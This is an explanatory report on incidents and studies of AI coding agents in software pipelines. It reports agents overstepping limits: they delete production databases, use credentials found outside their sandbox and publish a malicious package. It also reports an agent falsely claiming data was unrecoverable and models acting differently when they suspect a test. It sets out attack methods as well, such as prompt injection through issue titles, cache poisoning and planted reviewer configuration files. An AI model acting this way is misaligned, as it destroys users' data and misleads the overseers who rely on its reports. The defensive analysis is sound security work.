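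People can make the same mistake. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer posted an urgent request for help, *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026). The customer's database wouldn't start because two volumes were attached at the same location. The customer tried to fix this by deleting one of the volumes through the same interface, but picked the one with the live data. The customer describes the mistake as their own, not an agent's.

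This gives some support to Amazon's point that the same accident can happen without AI. It also suggests that Railway missed a warning. If, after the first accident, the company had extended its 48-hour delay to programs, Crane could have cancelled the second deletion.

Railway has since made the change and now also delays the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab says the problem therefore "can’t happen moving forward", which is a little too confident, because a delay only helps if someone notices the deletion in time. Crane noticed within minutes because his whole business stopped. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive on a Friday afternoon, the 48 hours will run out on Sunday afternoon, before anyone is back at work.

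### How much data came back, and when

Published accounts differ on whether PocketOS permanently lost its data. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, lists a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

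The later reports that the data was recovered are correct. Crane published his post on Saturday 25 April, before the recovery, and much of the coverage repeated it. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, for ABC News, that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. (Tom's Hardware dates the announcement Monday, probably because of time zones.) Railway separately confirmed the recovery to Live Science, in *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The recent data was therefore missing for about two days.

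Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say that the recovery took 30 minutes, but they are counting from when the two of them got in touch, not from the deletion. The 30-hour figure is roughly how long Crane had been waiting when he wrote his post. By then his customers were working again from the old backup, with large gaps in their records, so the outage was not complete for all 30 hours.

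The data survived because Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case a data centre fails, even if a customer hasn't asked for backups. Crane evidently didn't know this, and the deletion had made his ordinary backups look unavailable on Railway's website. He says he contacted the company publicly within ten minutes, but 30 hours later it still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

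This deletion shouldn't count as reversible just because the data came back. A team that lets an agent act alone because its actions are reversible needs to know in advance how long a recovery takes and what it costs. Crane knew neither, and for two days he had good reason to think the data was gone. The recovery probably didn't end the work, since someone still had to merge the recovered database with the bookings customers had taken over the weekend.

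### Written instructions and enforced limits

Crane had given the agent a file of rules telling it never to guess and never to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. He later showed the file to ServiceNow for *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*. ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, so it has an interest in the conclusion that such rules are not enough, but the case supports that conclusion.

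When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated every principle it was given. This reply is the most quoted evidence that the agent broke its rules, but as Live Science points out, it is weak evidence about what went wrong. A language model produces text that fits the conversation, so it is likely to apologize when a furious customer demands an explanation. ServiceNow adds that a model can write a fluent explanation with no causal connection to what happened. A log of the files the agent opened and the requests it sent is much better evidence.

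The one useful detail in the confession is a quoted rule that forbids destructive commands in git, the program developers use to record versions of their code. Read literally, the rule doesn't cover deleting a disk at a cloud provider. Most people would see that it applies even more strongly to the disk, and the agent acknowledged this in its confession, but only after the deletion. Written rules can therefore fail either because the agent disregards them or because their author didn't think of the case.

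An earlier deletion, in July 2025, is a clearer example of an agent disregarding a rule. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the project was under a "code and action freeze" and that the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent changed the live database anyway and deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

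In many pipelines, a code freeze is a setting that makes the server reject all merges and deployments until someone lifts the freeze. The agent's commands went through during Lemkin's freeze, so in practice the freeze was only an instruction to the agent, which kept the same power over the database.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and the data was gone forever, as Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation*. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and recovered the data. If he had believed the agent, he might have started rebuilding the database by hand. Teams that allow agents to take only reversible actions should therefore decide for themselves which actions those are, because an agent can be as wrong about what is reversible as about what it is allowed to do.

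An enforced limit holds whatever the model decides. For example, an agent with a read-only database login can't delete data, even if it concludes that it should. Crane also wants providers to build limits into their tokens and interfaces, and to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself before destructive operations.

ServiceNow goes further and argues that only the systems around the model failed. But the model also failed, because it tried to solve a login problem by deleting storage, when a more careful model would have taken a minute to ask Crane. The better reason to focus on the surrounding systems is that the people who use agents can change them. Crane could have kept the token somewhere else, for example, whereas he had no way to retrain Claude.

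Enforced limits can also break. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor agent had deleted files and shut down running programs. The user typed an instruction to run nothing, but the agent ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to confine the agent to planning. Confirmation requests can fail too, because people who receive dozens a day stop reading them. Two independent limits are therefore safer than one. At PocketOS, a token that could only edit domains would have prevented the deletion, and a 48-hour delay would have let Crane reverse it.

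### How often current models overstep

These cases show that agents sometimes exceed their authority, but not how often, because nobody knows how many similar tasks ended without trouble. The models have also changed. Anthropic has released several generations since Claude Opus 4.6 and now tests whether new models try to access things they shouldn't.

Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. The testers had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and most of the tasks were impossible to solve without leaving it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in 3.1%. Two of Anthropic's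 other recent models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, did so in 3.3% and 5.1%.

This is a large improvement, and the tests resemble what happened at PocketOS, where an agent got stuck on its task and found a key that would let it carry on. But a company can't use these rates to predict how often its own agents will misbehave. The tests exaggerate the problem in one respect, because most routine tasks can be finished without breaking any rules, which gives an agent less reason to break them.

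They may understate it in another. Mythos 5.2 and its more widely available counterpart, Fable 5.2, said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, some of the fall from 39% to 3.1% could reflect better detection of tests rather than better conduct, and the published rates can't separate the two.

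*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes another Anthropic evaluation that gives models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help. Recent Claude models reached outside in between a fifth and a third of cases, but went on to behave in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models did. The most likely reason these rates are so much higher than the 3.1% is that reaching outside is a broader category than using the credentials or files found there. The scenarios may also differ.

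The difference between looking and using matters for pipelines because an agent that only looks around outside its sandbox hasn't deleted anything. But it may have read a customer's data or a password, which is then in its working text and could end up in a log or a public comment.

O'Rahilly and Kaviani also found that simple measures made models reach outside the sandbox up to 96% less often. One measure they discuss is describing the sandbox and its rules to the model. Written instructions can therefore be worthwhile, despite what happened to Crane and Lemkin. But even a 96% reduction leaves one case in 25, so a team still needs another safeguard against the rest when a mistake could destroy a database.

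Lapses are much rarer in records of actual use than in tests built to tempt a model. In its report on the 5.1 models, Anthropic describes a group of lapses that occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. The models were trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of their own, and the same seems true of Kiro and the PocketOS agent. The share of tasks affected could be much higher than 0.01%, because an agent may need hundreds of responses for one task. If a completion means a single response and a task takes 200 of them, a rate of 0.01% could affect up to 2% of tasks. Most such lapses would do no lasting damage, but monitoring can miss some.

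A newer model can improve in one respect and get worse in another. Mythos 5.1 used outside credentials or files about half as often as Mythos 5, but in the same report Anthropic describes it as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often follows instructions to assert claims it knows to be false. An external testing partner also saw it exploit a weakness in its sandbox to read files outside the sandbox, an incident Anthropic rated as low severity. A team that widens an agent's permissions because one model behaved well should test the next model before switching to it.

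In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

Better models reduce the risk, but teams can also make it rarer for an agent to get stuck with a usable key within reach. Suppose this happens 100 times a month at a company, and its agents behave as the models did in Anthropic's first set of tests. They would use the key about 39 times at the rate for Mythos 5 and about three times at the rate for Mythos 5.2. Even three is a lot if the key can delete the customer database. If the company moves its keys out of reach, the 100 occasions fall towards zero, whichever model it uses.

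## Cline: how an issue-sorting agent exposed the release process

Moving keys out of an agent's reach isn't always enough, because the agent may be able to change something that a job with the keys will use later. The pipeline of Cline, an open-source coding agent with more than five million installs, had this weakness for seven weeks. An agent that sorted the project's bug reports had no permission to publish software, but any stranger could influence it and, through it, reach the job that published a new version every night. In February 2026 someone used one of Cline's publishing tokens to release a version that the company hadn't authorised.

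### What the triage agent could do

On 21 December 2025, Cline added a workflow in which Claude read each new issue and wrote a first response. Rizwan (2026) of Cline explains in *Post-mortem* that any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, and that the agent could run shell commands. The workflow's token gave permission to read the code and edit issues, but not to push code.

Cline had therefore limited the token but let everyone trigger the agent, the reverse of the usual pattern that Ogenrwot and colleagues found.

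The workflow copied each issue's title into the agent's instructions, so a stranger could put a prompt injection in the title. In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) tested this on a copy of the repository, using an injection that told the agent to install a package before continuing the triage. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instruction in every attempt. Installing a package can run code that the agent never sees, so once Claude agreed, it could not check what the code did. A newer model might refuse more often, but an attacker can open another issue and try again.

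A successful attacker would control only a temporary machine, and the only secret stored there was Cline's API key for Claude. Someone who reviewed only this workflow might reasonably have concluded that the worst outcome was a large Claude bill and some vandalised issues.

### The shared cache

A cache is a store of files that a system keeps so that it doesn't have to download or build them again. For example, a build job that needs hundreds of packages can save them in the cache under a label, and later jobs can load them quickly using the same label.

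Any workflow that ran on the main branch could read and write the repository's GitHub cache, even if the workflow file never mentioned caching. The triage job could therefore write to the cache from which Cline's nightly release job restored its packages.

GitHub doesn't let a job overwrite an existing cache entry, which should have protected the nightly job, but it deletes old entries when the cache is too full. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until the genuine files were deleted, then save altered files under their labels. Khan points out that this had recently become much easier. On 20 November 2025, GitHub began deleting old entries immediately instead of once a day, so an attacker could do all of this within one run of the triage agent.

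The nightly job would then restore the altered files and run them while it held Cline's publishing tokens. Neither job looks dangerous on its own, since the triage job had no publishing tokens and the nightly job took no text from strangers. No code connected the two jobs, so a reviewer could have read the code for both without seeing the link. A list of the agent's permissions would not have included the most dangerous thing it could do, which was to get altered files run by a job that held the publishing tokens.

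Cline also required a maintainer's approval for its main releases, but the approval protected only the workflow that published them. Anyone with a nightly token could publish a main release without running that workflow, because the registries tie a token to a publisher or a package, and Cline used the same publisher and package for nightly and main releases.

### From private report to unauthorised release

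Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026, through GitHub and by email. Khan then contacted a Cline developer and the chief executive, and emailed the security address again, but received only a ticket number. On 9 February, Khan published the details. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and later told Khan that its slow response had been unacceptable.

The company also began to rotate its credentials, issuing new ones and cancelling the old. This worked for the tokens used to publish Cline's extension for code editors. But for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, someone deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Cline checked its organisation's management page on npm and saw no active tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed one.

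Cline had a chance to catch the mistake the next day, when an anonymous emailer told Khan that they had working Cline credentials for npm and OpenVSX, a registry of editor extensions. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had rotated all its credentials and that no old token was still valid.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes later, partly because it lacked the usual signed record of where it was built, but people could still install it. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and deprecated the bad one at 11:30, according to its advisory in GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026). The release had been live for about eight hours,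 and Likhith estimates that it was downloaded about 4,000 times.

### How someone got the token

In the post-mortem, Rizwan confirms that the triage agent was vulnerable, that Cline failed to cancel an exposed token, and that a third party used this token to publish. Rizwan also explains how an attacker "could" reach the tokens through the triage agent, but doesn't state that the thief took this route.

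The Hacker News (2026) states as fact that the release happened through Khan's route, although it also reports that nobody knows who was behind it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* describes the same route only as reported.

The best public evidence comes from Khan, who kept watching Cline's release jobs while waiting for a reply. Several nightly runs between 31 January and 3 February failed in an unusual way that matches the behavior of a tool Khan had published to demonstrate cache attacks. Khan concluded that someone had apparently tampered with the cache, probably through the triage agent.

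Another account, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, claims with high confidence that an unknown person found Khan's public test repository while Khan was still trying to reach Cline, and used the method tested there to steal the npm credentials. If this is right, Khan's research helped the attacker, although Khan never ran the attack on Cline's own repository.

The timing also suggests that the theft came before the public disclosure. On 9 February Cline removed the triage agent within half an hour and stopped its release jobs from using the cache, so anyone who first read about the flaw that day had very little time to exploit it. Together with the failed runs, this makes the triage route the most likely explanation. The public evidence doesn't exclude another leak, such as a token copied from a developer's laptop, but Cline needed to close the triage route in either case.

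### How much harm the release did

The only change in version 2.3.0, apart from its number, was a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent that Cline's users hadn't asked for. Cline compared the release with the previous one and found that the main program was identical. It also reports that nobody accessed user data and that its editor extensions were unaffected.

Security companies disagreed about how dangerous this was. Likhith describes OpenClaw as an ideal foothold for an attacker because it can run commands, read a user's files, and normally runs a background service. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, rates the impact as low and compares the release to a prank. Plate has the better argument about the immediate harm, because the script didn't install or start the background service, so OpenClaw wasn't running and could do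 very little.

The figure of 4,000 downloads is plausible. Plate gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days up to the incident, an average of about 4,650 every eight hours. So the bad version seems to have gone out at roughly the normal rate, to whoever installed Cline that morning. Automated systems probably made some of those downloads, so fewer than 4,000 people may have been affected.

The harm was small mainly because the person with the token chose a harmless program. The same kind of script could have stolen passwords from every machine that ran it, and Cline had nothing in place to prevent this. An attacker who had also taken the extension tokens and used them before 9 February could have sent malicious code to far more users whose editors update automatically. A team learning from the case should plan for that outcome rather than for an unwanted installation of OpenClaw.

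### The repairs

Cline removed its triage agents and promised that any future automation of this kind will be read-only, with no shell access. This is the most important fix to the agent itself because, as Rizwan admits, letting a model run commands while it reads strangers' text is equivalent to giving every GitHub user a shell. Sorting issues rarely requires a shell. However, an agent without one can't run the program to reproduce a bug, and a strictly read-only agent can't add a label unless a separate component does it, as in GitHub Agentic Workflows.

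Cline also stopped using the cache in any job that handles publishing credentials. Builds take a few minutes longer, but removing the link between the issue-sorting agent and the release jobs is worth the delay. The weakness of this fix is that whoever adds the next release job has to remember not to use the cache.

GitHub has since made a similar protection automatic. *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) describes a change in June that stops a job from writing to the main branch's cache if outsiders can trigger it, as they could with Cline's triage job. Jobs that run on a schedule can still write to the cache, so the new default doesn't cover an agent that runs every night and reads the day's new issues, even though strangers wrote some of that text. Teams can now close this gap with a GitHub setting that limits cache access for each workflow or job.

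The third fix was to publish to npm only through trusted publishing. Instead of storing a token, the project tells npm which workflow may publish. The workflow gets a new credential each time it runs, and the credential soon expires, so one stolen in early February would not work on the 17th.

Plate and Likhith both report that Cline had already set this up before the unauthorised release. But it hadn't disabled publishing with the old kind of token, so the thief could bypass the new system. The real improvement therefore came from getting rid of the long-lived tokens.

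Even so, a short-lived identity doesn't help if an attacker controls the release job. In May 2026 an attacker opened a pull request that altered the shared cache of TanStack, a family of popular JavaScript libraries. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the release job later restored the altered files, and the attacker's code used the job's identity to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. The attacker didn't steal an npm token. The releases carried TanStack's genuine publishing identity, according to Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321*, so they didn't show the change of publisher that had given away the Cline release.

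The TanStack attack didn't involve an agent, which suggests that the shared cache is the more basic problem. An agent with a shell is just one way for an attacker to reach it. SLSA (2026), a security standard for software builds, requires that no build be able to put false entries into a cache that another build uses. Meeting this requirement protects a project whether the attacker comes in through an agent or a pull request.

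npm now also has a stronger option for the last step. GitHub (2026) reports that since May a project can make each new version wait until a person approves it with a second login factor. This should have stopped both attacks, since neither a stolen token nor a hijacked job could have released anything alone. But a project that publishes every night would need someone to approve a release every night. Khan's suggestion of a separate package for nightly versions, with credentials that work only for that package, would let a team reserve human approval for the main releases.

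Cline's last completed repair requires the least effort. When Cline rotates a credential, it now tests whether the old one still works instead of relying on a management page. One harmless request to npm with the exposed token would have revealed the mistake on 9 February, because npm would have accepted the token when it should have refused it.

Cline is also setting up a process with deadlines for answering security reports. This could matter more than any of the technical changes, because a reply in the first week of January would have closed the route well before the suspicious failures at the end of the month. Khan notes that Aikido Security had already publicly described the same misconfiguration.

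### When other companies' software runs what an agent publishes

A published package can reach machines whose owners have never heard of the agent that made it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an extreme case. Claude Mythos 5 was taking part in a hacking exercise against a fictional company. Anthropic had told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

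The model found setup instructions that told the company's staff to install a Python package that didn't exist. It opened an account on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, and published a malicious package under that name. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The hidden code sent back the security company's credentials, and the model used them to get into more of that company's systems.

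Anthropic first attributed this mainly to the model's belief that everything was simulated. Anthropic (2026) later judged that account too generous, because the model had explained away strong evidence that the internet was real. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

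These rates don't apply to an ordinary release agent, because it hasn't been told to attack anything. But the 15 systems would have run the package regardless of why it was published. When PyPI removed the package, it prevented further downloads but didn't help the machines that had already run it. Publishing is therefore irreversible, even though a maintainer can withdraw a version in seconds.

People who install packages can partly protect themselves. GitHub reports that version 12 of npm's installer turns off installation scripts by default, which would have blocked the one in Cline's release. Since July 2026, Dependabot has also waited at least three days before proposing a new version, unless the update fixes a security hole. Both bad releases were withdrawn well within three days. A malware scanner can't wait that long because it has to find bad packages early, so its owner needs to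 run it on a machine with no credentials worth stealing.

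## GitInject: testing reviewing agents in live workflows

The attack on Cline depended on one project's settings. To test agents in other workflows, Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject, a framework that attacks reviewing and triage agents in real GitHub workflows. They published their results in June 2026 and revised them in the autumn. Projects keep instructions for agents in configuration files. The main finding is that a stranger can include such a file in a proposed change, and the agent reviewing the change may obey it as if the project's owner had written it.

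The researchers chose five workflows, with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, and devised eleven attacks. Some steal a credential or list the owner's private repositories. Others make the agent overlook a security flaw, or run up the owner's bill. The attacker can do only what any GitHub user can, such as open a pull request or post a comment. Not every attack fits every workflow, so the researchers tested 23 combinations, and 15 worked on at least one model.

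### How a test runs

GitInject creates a new public repository, installs the workflow and submits the attack as a pull request, issue or comment. GitHub runs the workflow as it would for any other project. GitInject then checks the repository for signs that the attack succeeded, such as a token in a public comment, and deletes everything. The researchers repeated each test five times per model. They owned all the repositories and paid for the agents, so they put no outside project at risk.

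GitInject didn't use a model to judge whether a theft had worked, because text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. It needed a model to judge misleading reviews, where the attack succeeds if a warning is missing. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored those reviews, and the researchers checked every verdict by hand. They also ran the reviews without the attack to see whether the agent would normally find the flaw.

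The workflows kept the settings their vendors publish, except for Google's. For Google, the researchers switched to a trigger that lets a workflow use the repository's secrets when an outsider opens a pull request. Google documents this option with a security warning. The first version of the paper describes all four providers as vulnerable in their default configuration, which overstates the result for Google. The Gemini results apply to projects that have accepted the riskier setting, perhaps because they want automatic reviews of outside contributions.

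### Instructions that seem to come from the owner

Claude looks for project instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, OpenAI's Codex in AGENTS.md and Gemini in GEMINI.md. An owner might use the file to explain how to run the tests or which coding style to follow.

A reviewing workflow usually begins by copying the project's files as they would look after the merge. If the contributor has added or changed the configuration file, the copy includes their version. The agent's software loads this file before the agent reads the pull request and treats it as guidance from the owner. A stranger can therefore give the agent instructions for reviewing their own pull request.

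In one test, the pull request added code that protects web forms with secret tokens. The code took slightly longer to reject a wrong token if the first part was right, so an attacker who measured these delays could work out a token piece by piece, in about 8,000 requests instead of an impossibly large number. Claude spotted the flaw in an ordinary review. When the pull request also contained a configuration file that excluded this kind of code from the review, Claude raised only points unrelated to security and wrote that the token comparison was handled appropriately.

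The position of the text seems to matter more than its wording. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused an instruction in the description of a pull request but followed the same instruction in GEMINI.md. GitInject also tested ten new model-written versions of each of two attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 worked when placed in the configuration file but failed when placed in the description. Model developers have evidently made progress in teaching models to distrust a stranger's pull request, but this doesn't help when the software presents the stranger's text as the repository owner's.

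Isbarov and colleagues argue that this trust is hard to remove, because a configuration file is useful only if the agent obeys it. That is true of the owner's file, but the software could load that file from the main branch, where someone with authority has already accepted it, instead of loading the contributor's version.

Anthropic has done this for some files. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, Claude Code Action used to load a configuration file for external tools from the contributor's branch, which let a contributor run code and steal secrets. Since version 1.0.74, the action has restored that file and a folder of Claude's settings from the branch that would receive the change. The entry doesn't mention CLAUDE.md, the file used in GitInject, so the fix may not cover it. Google made a related change in April 2026. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g*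 (2026) describes stricter rules for which folders Gemini's command-line program trusts in automatic runs, introduced after a vulnerability with the maximum severity score of 10.

GitHub made the opposite choice for its own reviewer, Copilot. On 17 July, the day after the entry about Claude Code Action appeared, GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot would read instructions from the branch with the proposed changes instead of the main branch. Developers can now test new instructions before merging them, a convenience for teams whose members trust each other. For a public project, reading instructions from the proposed branch is the arrangement that GitInject exploited. GitHub also put Copilot's reviews behind a firewall, which may make it harder to send secrets out but can't correct a misleading review. The researchers didn't test Copilot, so it may resist these attacks for other reasons. GitHub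 could keep most of the convenience by reading instructions from the proposed branch only when its author already has permission to push to the repository.

### Resistance in nine models

The researchers ran the attacks on nine models. This table leaves out the attack on the owner's bill and the tests of Cline's workflow.

| Model | Attacks that worked from a pull request or issue | Attacks that worked from a configuration file |
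|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both configuration-file attacks, while the other seven models followed both. Those seven included Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini in the experiment, so the results don't show that newer models have solved the problem. Two attacks per model are also too few to show why some resisted. The experiment didn't include today's leading models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. These may do better, but a team that plans to rely on one would have to test it.

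The headline figure of 15 successes in 23 combinations overstates the risk for a team with a recent model, because a combination counts as a success if the attack worked on any model. For example, stealing a token through a pull request's description worked only on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The attack that listed private repositories also worked only on that model, and the researchers confirmed it only in Cline's workflow. Among the attacks that steal or mislead, only those that used Gemini's configuration file still worked on the newest model tested from each of the three large companies.

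An attack that runs up the owner's bill worked against agents from all four providers, and the affected models included Opus 4.7. The attacker submits a very long pull request and gets the agent to write a very long reply. A model has little reason to refuse, since reading and writing is its job. One such pull request cost the owner $1.11, or $0.32 if the agent refused, because it still had to read the text. The projected cost of a hundred is $32 to $111. Most companies wouldn't notice this, but it could use up a volunteer project's monthly budget.

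### Why simulators missed most of the attacks

Researchers often test agents in a simulator, which is faster and safer than attacking a live system. The simulator gives the agent imitation tools that return prepared answers without running any commands. Isbarov and colleagues ran comparable attacks in three simulators and checked the results against live runs. Of the 14 attacks that worked live, AgentDojo missed ten, and InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all 14.

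Many of the misses occur because the simulated machine lacks a settings file that a real one has. GitHub's standard step for copying a project's code leaves the workflow's token in that file for later steps to use, and a hijacked agent can read it there. In the simulation, the agent follows the attacker's instruction but gets an empty answer, so the simulator records a failed attack even though the model behaved just as badly as it would have in the live run.

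A simulator can also raise a false alarm. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers used to suggest attacks, proposed moving a release label to unreviewed code. This worked in all five attempts from the repository owner's account. From an outsider's account, the workflow never started, because it needs information that GitHub doesn't supply for contributions from outside copies of a project. A simulator would be unlikely to include that rule, and without it would have reported a serious vulnerability that outsiders couldn't exploit.

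The researchers built the comparison from ten kinds of task, six of which need something that exists only on a real machine. The simulators were bound to miss those six, so AgentDojo's 71.4% miss rate is not a general error rate for simulators. The live results also changed between the two versions of the paper, from 80 successes and 20 failures in 100 cases to 14 successes and 55 failures in 69. Dropping cases can't raise the number of failures from 20 to 55, so at least 35 results must have changed. AgentDojo's miss rate barely moved, from 71.2% to 71.4%, but it is now based on far fewer successful attacks.

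The comparison shows that passing a simulated test is weak evidence of safety in a pipeline, because the simulator may lack what an attacker would steal. Simulation is still useful for quick experiments. The researchers themselves use a shortcut that rebuilds the text an agent would receive and sends it straight to the model. Each attempt takes under five seconds, whereas a live run takes one or two minutes to set up. They then confirm promising attacks in live runs.

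### What the defences stop and what they cost

The simplest defence is a one-line setting that stops GitHub's copying step from leaving the token behind. It doesn't affect review quality, and Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every repository that uses this step, with or without an agent. But the setting doesn't protect the key that the agent needs to access its model, because the workflow stores that key elsewhere.

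A project can also take away the agent's ability to run commands. This blocked GitInject's attempts to steal secrets through configuration files, though an attacker might find another way to reach a secret. As with Cline's triage agent, the restriction does little harm unless the agent has to run the program.

The workflow can delete the configuration files from its copy before the agent starts, or reject any pull request that changes them. Both measures also affect honest contributors who want to improve the project's instructions, and a rule covering all files of the same type would also apply to ordinary documentation. Keeping the list of files complete is hard because vendors keep adding new kinds. Gemini's program can load commands from another type of file in the repository, and Claude Code Action supports custom tools written in two programming languages. The researchers didn't try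 to attack through these, but a filter that checks only for the three familiar names would miss them.

The bluntest measure is an author filter, which runs the agent only for project members so that outsiders can't reach it with a pull request. A limit on the size of contributions can cap the cost of the billing attack, but it also blocks some large, legitimate contributions.

The researchers tested several defence configurations against nine of the attacks, leaving out the two that use issues because the defences apply only to pull requests. They also checked whether the agent could still do five useful jobs, including finding a vulnerability, noticing missing tests and spotting outdated documentation. Their recommended low-cost combination stopped seven of the nine attacks and preserved four of the five jobs. Adding an author filter stopped all nine attacks but preserved only three jobs.

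The researchers chose the nine attacks, and a real attacker who learns which ones work will use those, so two out of nine doesn't mean that a project has a 22% risk. The author filter affects some projects more than others. A company whose employees write all its code loses almost nothing, because it has no outsiders to exclude. A popular open-source project could lose the agent's help with most of its pull requests, and its maintainers probably most want a second opinion on the ones from strangers.

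### Why removing merge permission is not enough

A cautious team might let the agent comment on a pull request but not merge it, so that a hijacked agent can't accept a bad change by itself. But the agent still reads the planted configuration file, and its review is just as misleading. In the example with the secret tokens, the maintainer would see a sensible-looking review that raises a few small points and endorses the flawed code. If the maintainer trusts the review and merges the change, the flaw enters the project.

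The restriction therefore helps only if the person who merges also examines the code independently, which takes up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. A maintainer can save some of that time by first checking, in a few seconds, whether the pull request touches any file that the agent treats as instructions. A first-time contributor rarely has an innocent reason to rewrite the rules for reviewers in the same change as security code.

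A popular rule for limiting what agents can do also does not prevent misleading reviews. The version that Microsoft (2026) recommends rules out Willison's "lethal trifecta" and treats the ability to change things as no less risky than the ability to send information out. This protects well against theft, but an agent that reads strangers' code and posts comments, with no access to secrets, complies with the rule and can still tell a maintainer that dangerous code is fine.

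### The limits of five runs

Every attack either worked in all five runs on a given model or failed in all five. Such uniform results are unusual for language models, and they look more certain than they are. By the paper's method, five failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 43.4%. An attack that works one time in ten would fail all five runs more often than not, and an attacker can try again, as with Cline. The zeros for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 are encouraging, but a project that receives hundreds of outside contributions a year needs more than five runs to rely on them.

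The experiment also covers only eleven attacks, so an agent that resisted all of them could still be vulnerable to others. To check whether the problem was confined to GitHub, the researchers built similar Claude workflows for GitLab and Hugging Face and tried two attacks. GitLab gave the same results as GitHub, but on Hugging Face, platform details changed the outcome for one of the routes. Results could also differ on other pipeline software.

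GitInject does not cover workflow runs that a person must approve first. GitHub can hold an outsider's workflow until a maintainer approves it. Until then, the agent does not run, so none of these attacks can work. After approval, the agent is as exposed as it was in the experiment. The protection therefore depends on whether the maintainer notices the planted file before approving, which GitInject cannot measure.

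### How many public workflows are exposed

Two other groups published searches for vulnerable workflows in May 2026. One scanned 13,392 workflows that use a language model, checking whether a stranger's text could reach the model and then influence a sensitive operation. The scanner flagged 519. After reviewing these by hand, the researchers judged 496 exploitable, or 3.7% of the workflows scanned. In 84.5% of the exploitable workflows, the danger came from a later script that used the model's output, which is the improper output handling that OWASP warns about. The model in such a workflow may have no dangerous tools itself.

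The other group looked for workflows that an attacker could actually hijack, for example to leak a credential, and tested them by running copies in its own repositories. It found 4,174 among 112,568 workflows on GitHub. (The study's abstract gives 4,714, probably a typo.) This is also 3.7%, but the match is a coincidence because the two collections differ. The second group's workflows came from 55,684 active repositories. If only 2.3% of those used agents, as in the sample that Ogenrwot and colleagues studied, about 1,300 repositories would have to average more than three hijackable workflows each. So the collection probably contains far more users of agents than a random sample would, and the 3.7% shouldn't be applied to GitHub as a whole.

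Neither search counted actual attacks, but Microsoft did see attempts at prompt injection in public repositories, against workflows that use several vendors' agents.

The first search found 881 workflows in which a stranger's text had a path to a sensitive operation. Of these, 41.1% had an effective guard, such as a list of people allowed to start the agent. Most of the guards came with the ready-made component that runs the agent, and only 6.4% of the workflows had one that their own developers had added. Safer defaults from a few vendors would therefore probably protect more projects than better advice to thousands of developers.

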